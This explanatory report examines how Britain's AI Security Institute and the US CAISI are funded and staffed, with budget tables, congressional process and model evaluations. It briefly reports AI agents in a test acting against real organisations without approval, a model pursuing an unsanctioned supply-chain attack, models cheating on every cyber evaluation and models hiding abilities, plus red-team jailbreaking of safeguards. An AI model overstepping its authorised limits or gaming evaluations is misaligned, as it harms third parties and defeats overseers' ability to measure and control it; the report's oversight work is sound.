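# Funding and staffing government research on AI security

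## What is a government AI security research effort?

AI security research aims to measure dangerous capabilities in artificial intelligence systems, protect those systems from theft and attack, and keep them from causing serious harm through misuse or malfunction. The companies that build AI do a good deal of this research, and since 2023 several governments have also run their own research centres. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Neither is large. AISI reports having "100+" technical staff.

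The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes the usual argument for such a team, which is that a government without its own testers has to rely on companies' claims about what their products can do. It says competition leads companies to keep much of what they know about their best models secret, and the briefings policymakers get are rare and short on detail.

### A new model arrives

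On 7 April 2026, the company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that is unusually good at breaking into computers. AISI's staff evaluated the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its protections hold.

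Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real intrusion involves dozens of connected steps. The staff had therefore also built a cyber range, a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that they thought would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole path, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. The staff concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access, but they could not tell how it would perform against well-defended ones.

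Ministers were acting on the finding by 15 April. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, the technology secretary and the security minister (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) cited the tests and the institute's estimate that the abilities of frontier (most advanced) models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. They asked company boards to discuss cyber risk and put basic protections in place. They left out the caveat about the missing defenders. Such caveats tend to get lost between researchers and ministers unless the centre employs people who can speak to both.

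The April tests covered only cyberattacks. The procedure for biological and chemical weapons is slower, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it. Staff first ask the model more than 280 written questions in each subject. People with doctorates score only 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. Staff then have the model write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and score these out of ten, with a score under five meaning that something essential is missing. They check some of the protocols in a real laboratory. Finally, they run "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do with the model than without it. In one study, non-experts used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and their odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times those of a group with only the internet (confidence interval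 2.8 to 7.9). That is a large effect, though writing a feasible protocol is still some way from recovering the virus.

The centre must also test the model's safeguards, the training and filters that should make it refuse dangerous requests. AISI's specialists try to get round them with "jailbreaks", inputs that trick a model into complying. They have succeeded with every system they have tested, though of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort as the other for certain kinds of request. Timing matters most when a developer plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American centres tested it together and reported their findings on 23 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment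 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that the model was well behind the best American models at carrying out cyberattacks and that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting one.

In the same joint assessment, four publicly released models had completed the 32-step attack by July, the best of them in 7 attempts out of 10. No model could finish this test before April, but it was already becoming less useful for telling strong models apart, as AISI's staff had warned it would. IFP's budget estimate for the US centre assumes that evaluations, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so most of the engineering work comes at the start. That looks optimistic, at least in cybersecurity, where building tests is a running cost.

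### The people it takes

Machine-learning engineers run the models and build the software around them that draws out their best performance. Without that software, a test understates what a determined user could achieve. Cybersecurity specialists design the cyber ranges. Biologists and chemists write the questions, judge the protocols and know which results are too dangerous to publish. Staff also have to read records of what the model did, often hundreds of pages long, because a high score can be spurious. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

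Uplift studies are experiments on people, so they need social scientists to recruit participants, randomly assign them to groups and analyse the results. AISI also uses these skills to study whether chatbots can shift political opinions or make users emotionally dependent. Lawyers draft the agreements under which companies voluntarily share unreleased models. Intelligence analysts work on questions that tests cannot answer, such as who is using a foreign model and for what. The institute's leaders have similarly mixed backgrounds. Its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

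*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much larger US centre and suggests a rough division of its staff. Technical research would take 40–60% of staff, security work such as mock attacks 25–35%, policy and strategy 10–15%, and support, including legal and procurement, 15–20%. These are one proposer's ranges, but they show that such a centre would need many people who aren't programmers.

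The testing itself is hazardous, so the centre also has to employ engineers and guards. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's approval, and the institute has since changed the security of its test environment. Theft is also a risk, because some evaluations require the centre to hold a model's weights on its own machines. The FAS memo argues that this calls for secure compute, meaning computers protected well enough to hold secret data or AI models that states would try to steal.

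### In-house research, grants, standards and regulation

The research described so far is done in-house, and its costs for salaries, computing and security recur every year. A government can also fund outside researchers. AISI's Alignment Project, for instance, announced grants to 60 research projects in February 2026. Grant funding can grow faster than a payroll because a few competent people can judge proposals from many universities. But outside researchers seldom have the early access to unreleased models and the access to classified information that make a government team worth having.

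Standards work is cheaper and slower. On 24 November 2026 NIST published a draft guide to measuring uplift, with 90 days for public comment (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI. For an earlier document on monitoring AI systems, NIST held workshops with practitioners and reviewed the literature. The expense is mostly staff time over months or years, and companies are free to ignore the result.

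Regulation is a separate function from research. A regulator needs legal powers, inspectors to use them and lawyers to defend its decisions in court. Its costs rise with the number of firms it oversees, though it can often charge those firms a fee. The US centre is not a regulator. "We're not going to regulate it," the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said of AI in May 2025, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. AISI is also a research body, and tests models in collaboration with the companies. This keeps both centres cheap, but it leaves them reliant on companies' cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer can decline to take part in a voluntary federal review scheme.

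### Safety, security and the new names

Both centres began as "AI Safety Institutes" and dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, gives aligning systems with human values as an example of AI safety, and protecting systems from outside threats such as cyberattacks as an example of AI security.

AI security and safety research overlap. A criminal directing a model to break into a hospital's network is misuse, which counts as a security problem, while a model doing so unasked is a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as intended), which counts as a safety problem. Both attacks take the same skill, which researchers can measure on the same cyber range, and do the hospital the same harm. In AISI's accident, for example, a model under test, Mythos 5, pursued an unsanctioned attack on the software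 supply chain. Staff investigated why, treating a cybersecurity incident as a failure of alignment.

In Britain the new name changed little about the institute's work. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the name in Munich on 14 February 2025, and said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the work "won't change". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department covered, and that it had gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. He kept risks that come "from the models themselves" within its remit. The alignment grants came a year after the renaming, and the studies of persuasion and emotional dependence continued.

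The American change in June 2025 went further. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to compare American with foreign systems, to look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' models, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The tasks do not include alignment research, which AISI lists among its main areas. The model evaluations the centre has published since then cover Chinese systems from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, with American models for comparison.

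The centre's remit has remained unsettled. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigned classified cyber testing to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, and gave NIST only a consulting role. Later that month, US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, and asked that it continue publishing where possible. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared four weeks after the letter.

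The centre has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer revised in November 2026, links the new vocabulary to an executive order of 29 September 2026. Most writing on the centre's budget still calls it CAISI.

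### One dollar through Congress

An increase in the US centre's funding for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, would first appear in the president's budget request, a non-binding proposal to Congress that officials prepare many months ahead. This lag matters because the field moves quickly. IFP points out that the administration drew up its 2027 request for the centre before the release of Mythos Preview.

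On paper, Congress funds a programme in two steps. It first passes an authorisation, a law that creates the programme or sets a spending ceiling for it, and then an appropriation, a law that provides the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* explains that congressional rules presume this order so that members debate what the government should do separately from what it should spend. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) describes an authorisation of appropriations as "guidance" for later decisions. It provides no money itself, so a bill that authorises a sum for AI testing may lead to no funding. Congress also funds programmes whose authorisations have lapsed. CBO linked $461 billion of appropriations for 2022 to 422 expired authorisations, so a centre with no current authorisation may still receive money.

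Most agencies depend on appropriations that Congress must pass every year. *The Congressional Appropriations Process* (Saturno, Heniff and Lynch, 2016) describes several annual bills that together fund everything from defence to education. When the bills are late, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* defines as temporary funding in the absence of regular appropriations. It usually holds agencies at last year's level. An established laboratory can manage at that level for some months, but a centre that planned to double its staff has to freeze hiring, because the extra money was in the delayed bill. Congress can also add money mid-year through a supplemental appropriation, most often after an emergency.

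After Congress appropriates money, the White House budget office releases it to agencies in instalments. An agency "obligates" the money when it signs a contract or hires an employee, and the Treasury records an "outlay" when the payment goes out, sometimes in a later fiscal year.

A president can also assign new work without providing new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June 2026 order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse it was to set up.

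### One pound through a spending review

The British funding process is shorter. In a spending review, the Treasury (the finance ministry) negotiates with each department and sets its budget for several years at once, with separate limits for day-to-day costs and for capital such as buildings and computers. Ministers in the science and technology department then divide its budget among many recipients, including AISI. Parliament still votes on the money each year, but it votes on the department's totals, and a government with a majority can expect them to pass.

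The director of AISI can therefore plan further ahead than an American counterpart who waits for Congress to approve funding each autumn. This protection is limited, because one department decides the institute's share and ministers can change it without a new law.

### Reading a headline figure

A sum in a news story may come from any of these stages. IFP puts the US centre's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, which combines an appropriation of up to $10 million with half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, and IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million. All four numbers get called the centre's "budget", but none of them is the amount it spent.

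Comparisons between countries also go wrong when they mix different kinds of funding figures. The FAS memo puts the US centre's budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. It lists $10 million a year for the US centre, but £100 million of "initial funding" over an unstated period for the British one. The British centre, AISI, now gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, which can be compared with an American annual budget. It also advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing, but that figure is the value of national machines it shares with other users, so AISI can't spend it on salaries.

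## How has the United States funded its AI centre?

Congress has given the US centre about $10 million a year since 2024. The larger sums in news stories are requests, loans, amounts in bills that have not passed, or totals for all of NIST's work on AI. The table sorts the main figures by status.

| Status | Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 2027 | $27 million | The centre |
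| Authorised in a House bill that is not yet law | 2027–2032 | $20 million a year | The centre |
| Offered as an amendment to that bill, then withdrawn | 2027–2032 | $100 million a year | The centre |
| Appropriated | 2024 and 2025 | $10 million a year | The centre |
| Appropriated | 2026 | Up to $10 million | The centre |
| Appropriated | 2026 | At least $55 million | All AI work at NIST, including the centre |
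| Appropriated by stopgap | 2027, until 11 December 2026 | Roughly the 2026 rate | The centre and the rest of NIST |
| Borrowed | Two years, including 2026 | $10 million | The centre |

### A centre founded without a budget

The Biden administration announced the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, a month into fiscal year 2024. The budget request for that year predated the institute, but Congress still provided $10 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same figure for 2025 and 2026. Prices rose over those three years, so the centre's budget shrank a little in real terms.

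The centre has also borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money for computer systems. IFP's figure for 2026 includes this loan. A loan can pay for testing infrastructure, but it is a poor way to pay salaries, because it runs out and agencies normally have to repay at least part of it from later budgets.

NIST funds the centre from a larger budget line for AI, and it did not use all of that line in fiscal 2025. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the agency had $51.0 million for AI that year and obligated $38.2 million, or 75%. Its quantum programme obligated 97% of its appropriation and its biotechnology programme 98%. NIST gives no reason for the difference, and the figures do not separate the centre from the agency's other AI work. The agency could carry unspent money forward, and it planned to obligate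 $70.0 million on AI in 2026, $14.0 million more than that year's appropriation. The $12.8 million left over in 2025 was still more than the centre's whole appropriation, which weakens the argument that the centre lacks only money.

### The 2026 appropriation

The administration asked Congress to cut NIST's funding by $325 million for fiscal 2026. A House panel voted to raise it instead, MeriTalk reported. President Trump signed the final law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

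The centre's share appears in the joint explanatory statement, in which the two chambers tell agencies how to divide the money in the law. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement as setting aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million for the centre. The centre's $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could have given it less and still followed the instruction. The $10 million is part of the $55 million, so adding the two overstates the total.

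NIST's overall budget grew in 2026, but its laboratories received less money. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), separates the agency's own research from "congressionally directed spending", which pays for projects that individual members of Congress choose. Funding for the laboratories fell from $857.2 million in 2025 to $843.9 million in 2026, while directed projects in the same account rose from nothing to $405.3 million. The research account's $392 million increase is therefore not evidence that NIST gained capacity to test AI.

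### The 2027 request

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $27 million for the centre, $16 million more than its existing base of $11 million. That base is $1 million above the maximum in the 2026 statement, and NIST does not explain why. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models, and is also meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

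NIST would spend $5.1 million of the increase, less than a third, on pay and benefits for 34 new positions. Most of the rest would go to research contracts ($3.0 million), other outside services ($2.1 million), communications and utilities ($1.9 million) and equipment ($1.8 million). NIST expects the 34 positions to provide only 25 full-time equivalents of work in the first year, because hiring takes time.

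NIST also says the centre would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase, and four without it. From 2029, it would publish twelve a year with the increase, and five without it. The number of reports is a crude measure of what Congress would get for the money, because it counts a short note on a minor model the same as months of work on a dangerous one and leaves out anything the centre tests in secret. The centre would also score worse if it obeyed an order to stop publishing, such as the one Senator Budd asked the White House about in June.

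Gates and Szakal give slightly different figures for the request, an increase of $17 million to a total of $28 million. They most likely measured the increase from a different base. NIST's AI line would rise by $17.0 million from the 2026 appropriation, but by $16.1 million from that appropriation after the agency adjusts it for inflation. The formal submission to Congress uses the adjusted base, so $27 million is the better figure to quote.

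The AI increase is the only one in NIST's request, which would cut the agency's total from $1.847 billion to $853.9 million. Most of that drop comes from removing $663.2 million of directed projects, but the laboratories would also lose money, including $29.5 million for quantum research, $20.4 million for biotechnology, and $4.5 million for cybersecurity and privacy. NIST would keep its biotechnology positions but cut that programme's contracts, grants, supplies and equipment. The centre tests models for biological and cyber threats, so the administration was proposing to expand AI testing while cutting NIST's research in two of the fields the tests depend on.

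### Where the 2027 money stands

The House Appropriations Committee approved H.R. 8845 by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST $1.3 billion, far more than the president requested. But according to Gates and Szakal's figures, the extra money would go to directed projects ($274.6 million) and to a programme advising small manufacturers ($175 million) that the president wanted to abolish. The laboratories would get $725.4 million, slightly less than he requested. That is $119 million less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. If the centre received its full $27 million from the laboratories' total, NIST would have to cut its other research even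 further.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November as a draft for a committee vote. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* names AI among the fields of research the committee supports at NIST and two other science agencies. This general support does not guarantee the centre any funding. The centre's share in 2026 depended on the words "up to" in the final joint statement, and Congress has not yet agreed on a joint statement for 2027.

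NIST is running on a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which appropriations chairman Tom Cole put forward in a text dated 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027. The amendment includes full-year budgets for Congress and for military construction and veterans, but not for the Commerce Department. If Congress passed it, the centre would spend nearly half of fiscal 2027 without the increase the administration asked for. NIST has to plan further ahead before it knows the outcome, because on Gates and Szakal's timeline it sends its fiscal 2028 request to the Commerce Department before Congress normally settles the 2027 budget.

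### Putting the centre into law

No law establishes the centre, so a commerce secretary could rename it, as Lutnick did in 2025, or close it. Members of Congress have tried to change this since at least 2024, when the House Science Committee approved a bill to create such a centre (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). A broader AI bill that reached Congress in April 2026 would also write the centre into law.

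The latest attempt is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026. The text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. It would have to:

- evaluate American and foreign AI systems, and arrange voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified testing;
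- assess and improve defences against jailbreaks, tampering, data leaks, attacks through the supply chain, and "extraction", in which an attacker copies a model by querying it;
- help NIST's laboratories write standards, and check whether companies adopt them;
- compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries;
- define, within 180 days and together with the intelligence director and other officials, which AI systems matter for national or economic security.

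The centre would get no regulatory powers. It could choose whether to publish its evaluations, but it would need a company's consent to release information from that company. Each year the commerce secretary would have to send Congress a report that included the centre's budget. That would be a small improvement, since outsiders now have to piece the figure together from several documents.

The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 for this work. That is twice the current appropriation, but $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. The figure would not bind appropriators, but opponents of an increase could cite it. The law would lapse five years after enactment. If the president signed it in early 2027, it would expire in early 2032, partway through the last fiscal year for which it authorises money.

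Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre would need, and the committee approved $20 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment, according to FedScoop.

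The House Science Committee was more willing to add work than money or staff. Its record of the session lists three successful amendments, all passed by voice vote. They cover standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their outputs, and the tracking of AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Sponsors withdrew all three amendments that would have added money or staff. Obernolte withdrew one for $100 million and another to lift a cap on specialist hires, and Lofgren withdrew one on appropriations and the "reimbursement of loans", a phrase that may refer to the Technology Modernization Fund debt.

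The bill allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study whether the centre should move elsewhere in the department or become a separate agency, and to recommend a level of funding. If members cannot tell what the centre needs, they could make the study compulsory and set a deadline before the next budget request.

By July Obernolte was saying the need would be "closer to $100 million a year". He is also working on a broader draft law with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Roll Call, it would combine the centre's legal basis with rules on the safety of frontier models, monitoring of AI's effects on jobs, a national computing resource for researchers, and a provision overriding many state AI laws. A funding increase that would not pass alone can pass as part of a large package, but this package also ties the centre to the fight over state laws, which is far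 more contentious than the centre itself. H.R. 9363 offers less money but has already won a unanimous committee vote.

### More duties, and other agencies' budgets

Presidential documents, as well as bills, have expanded the centre's work. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made it the lead for testing frontier models for national security risks. The plan also asked it to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to look for vulnerabilities in foreign systems that Americans use. The plan provided no money for this work. The administration first tried to fund it in the 2027 request, which NIST justified by the "rapidly expanding demands" on the centre. Congress would not normally release that money until at least fourteen months after the plan was published.

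President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave classified cyber testing to other agencies. That should relieve the centre of some expensive work, since classified testing needs secure buildings and cleared staff. But H.R. 9363, which the committee approved three weeks later, would have the centre arrange its own classified evaluations, including for cyber risks. If the bill becomes law and the order remains in force, two sets of officials could ask the same company for the same model and build similar tests at public expense. The bill requires the centre to consult the intelligence agencies, but its rule against duplicated work covers only other activities at NIST.

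Much American AI security research happens outside the centre, so its budget understates the national effort. The Action Plan called for a research programme on interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings), control, and resistance to attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead it, with help from the centre and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science. DARPA had already organised the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams competed to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The competition ended in August 2025. In 2023, NSF began a grant programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by the charity Open Philanthropy.

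The DARPA and NSF programmes do not substitute for the centre, because they mostly pay outside teams to work on problems that may take years, and neither agency is set up to test a new model in the week before its release. But they can supply the centre with testing methods. For instance, the centre's testers need better ways to detect whether a model is hiding an ability, and a university group with a three-year grant is more likely to invent one than a small team with a report due every few weeks.

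Some AI bills should be left out of the total. On the day it approved H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee also approved a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource gives researchers and students shared computing power and data. Some of them will work on security, but most of the benefit is to AI research in general. Six other bills in the package would give NIST further tasks, from running a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws to measuring the energy and water that data centres use. Even if the centre did none of this work, it would compete for staff and money inside an agency whose laboratory budget both the president and the House want to cut.

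### How quickly should the budget grow?

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", mainly to attract experts who could earn more in industry. Obernolte pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Support also extends beyond Washington's AI safety groups. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories, including the software company Workday and a software trade association, asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and the centre, but did not name a figure.

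The pace of releases is a better argument for the increase than any of these endorsements. Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi K3's weights only eleven days after releasing the model. NIST projects that without the increase, the centre would publish four reports in 2027. More than four models a year deserve such a report, and the tests also go out of date, as the 32-step cyber range began to do within months.

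One objection is that NIST obligated only 75% of its AI funds in 2025, so it might struggle with a sudden tenfold increase for one centre, and unspent balances are an easy target for the next round of cuts. This objection is strongest against providing $100 million in the first year. It is much weaker against $27 million, because most of the proposed increase would buy contracts, services and equipment, which do not depend on filling every vacancy. The 2025 figure also comes from a single year, in which the centre changed its name, its instructions and the administration it answered to.

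A larger budget for the centre could also mean less money for other work it needs. Under the House total, an extra $16 million for AI would mean deeper cuts to other NIST laboratories, including those that study cybersecurity and biotechnology. This is a stronger reason for Congress to add the money to NIST's total than to hold the centre at $10 million, since $16 million is only about 2% of what the House bill would give the laboratories.

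The uncertainty over the centre's role is harder to answer. Congress could pay for secure facilities, only for the White House to give the classified work to the National Security Agency. It could also pay for testers whose findings the administration does not want published. Extra capacity would also be of little use if developers declined to hand over their models, as both the June order and the House bill allow. These risks matter most for spending that is hard to reverse, such as buildings and specialised secure computers. Open testing of models that anyone can download carries almost none of these risks, and it is the centre's clearest mandate. Congress could fund this testing at the requested level now and hold back the money for classified facilities until it agrees with the White House on who should run them.

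## What do the United Kingdom and other governments spend?

Britain budgeted £66 million for AISI in the year to March 2026, about nine times the $10 million a year that Congress gives the US centre. The British government then planned a cut, but in October 2026 it announced an increase that should more than reverse it. Several other governments have set up bodies to test AI models, but few pay outside researchers, and their duties vary so much that their budgets would be hard to compare.

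### From a taskforce to a frozen budget

The institute began as a taskforce on large AI models, for which the government promised £100 million in 2023. That was start-up money with no fixed period, so the later fall to £66 million a year was not a cut. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its research budgets up to 2029/30. DSIT (2025) planned to cut the institute's funding by 9% in cash terms, from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in 2026/27, and then keep it at that level through 2029/30, for a total of £240 million over four years. The "£66m in funding per financial year" on AISI's website matches the 2025/26 budget but not the planned budgets for later years.

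Inflation would further reduce the real value of a frozen budget. The table shows the planned funding in 2025/26 prices if inflation ran at 2% a year (the Bank of England's target) or at 3%.

| Financial year | Planned budget | Real value at 2% inflation | Real value at 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | £66.0 million | £66.0 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | £58.8 million | £58.3 million |
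| 2027/28 | £60 million | £57.7 million | £56.6 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | £56.5 million | £54.9 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | £55.4 million | £53.3 million |

At 2% annual inflation, the institute would have 16% less to spend in real terms in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, and 19% less at 3%. Keeping pace with 2% inflation would have taken about £277 million over the four years, £37 million more than DSIT planned.

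The department's total research budget was due to grow in real terms. Of the nine organisations and programmes the department listed, only AISI and Britain's contribution to EU programmes would get less cash in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The EU contribution falls partly because a temporary guarantee scheme is winding down. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, would go from £184 million to £400 million.

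A footnote to DSIT's table says AISI's money is meant "to maintain current operations". This assumes the same work will cost the same each year, which is doubtful because AI tests go out of date and new ones need more computing power. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) points out that a model's measured ability keeps rising as evaluators use more computing power, so a tester on a tight budget will understate what the model can do. Cheaper computing and AI coding tools will offset some of the extra cost, but a flat budget probably buys less testing each year, even before inflation.

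The £60 million could also change, because DSIT describes its figures as a guide and reserves the right to move money between years or away from programmes that underperform. The institute's actual spending is harder to find, because in a budget memorandum for 2025/26, DSIT (2026) puts AI in the same spending line as broadband and the communications regulator, under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors".

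The memorandum may also explain why AISI has a planned budget for 2029/30. DSIT counts research as capital spending, and the 2025 spending review set capital budgets a year further ahead than day-to-day ones. AISI seems to have a budget for the extra year because its work is classed as research, even though its main cost is salaries.

### The October 2026 increase

John Healey, the chancellor (finance minister), changed the plan a year later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget of 28 October, promised the institute an additional £120 million. The Treasury attached no years to that sum, so the new annual budget depends on how ministers spread it:

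- over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the budget from £60 million to £100 million a year;
- over four years including the current one, it would raise it to £90 million;
- over two years, it would raise it to £120 million, after which the budget would drop back to £60 million.

All three figures are well above £66 million, and the increase is about three times what the institute needed to match 2% inflation. The three-year version seems most natural because the existing plan ends in March 2030. But HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) schedules another spending review for 2027, when ministers could reconsider funding for the later years.

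The increase was part of a larger package, and news coverage tends to run the parts together. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms". The part that concerns security comes to £479 million:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
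| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million |
| Cybersecurity in hospitals, schools and councils | £24 million |

AISI gets a quarter of this. Most of the rest pays for using AI as a defence, for example to detect dangerous pathogens or find software flaws, rather than studying the dangers of AI systems. The National Agentic Security Unit's work will be the closest to AISI's. It will detect and respond to AI agents operating outside their intended controls, so it will need many of the same specialists.

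The biosecurity initiative includes a £100 million laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits' face value is up to twice the government's contribution, but they cost the companies less than that and cannot be used to pay biologists. They also make one part of the government dependent on gifts from companies whose models another part tests.

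The institute is also moving from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet under Andy Burnham's government, according to a ministerial statement reported by Computer Weekly. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, is moving to a new business and science department. AISI will therefore no longer compete for money with DSIT's much larger science programmes, and will be closer to the people who act on its findings. It may also be more exposed to a change of prime minister.

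### What the British money buys

In its annual report for 2025/26, DSIT (2026) says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and employs over 100 technical staff. The institute's £66 million budget therefore comes to at most £660,000 per technical employee. That is far more than any of them earns, because the budget also covers policy and operations staff, computing and grants. AISI gives away Inspect, its taxpayer-funded software for running evaluations, so testers in other countries benefit too.

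The 2025 spending review included AISI's £240 million in a £2 billion plan to promote AI in Britain, or 12% of the total. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists the other main items, including up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies and a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research.

The institute also pays outside researchers. AISI says its grant funding totals more than £15 million, but doesn't say over how many years. One scheme, the Challenge Fund, has £5 million for work on preventing misuse, keeping AI systems under human oversight and protecting critical systems from failure. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives a limit of £200,000 per project, so the fund could support at least 25 projects. A £200,000 grant might pay for one or two researchers for a year, but not for experiments on the largest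 models.

The Alignment Project is the largest of the institute's schemes. The Paris Peace Forum calls it the first pooled international fund of its kind, meaning that several funders contribute to it. It paid for the 60 projects announced in February 2026. Its opening round has closed, though the institute is expected to run further academic programmes. Pooling lets a small British contribution support more research, but the fund's total therefore includes money that is not British public spending.

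AISI's grants are large by government standards but small compared with private giving. At October 2026 exchange rates, £15 million is about $20 million. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected to give about $40 million through a single call for technical AI safety research in 2025.

### Europe has more duties than research funding

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator as well as a centre of expertise. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Neither AISI nor the US centre enforces such rules, so the Office could have a larger staff than either without doing more testing.

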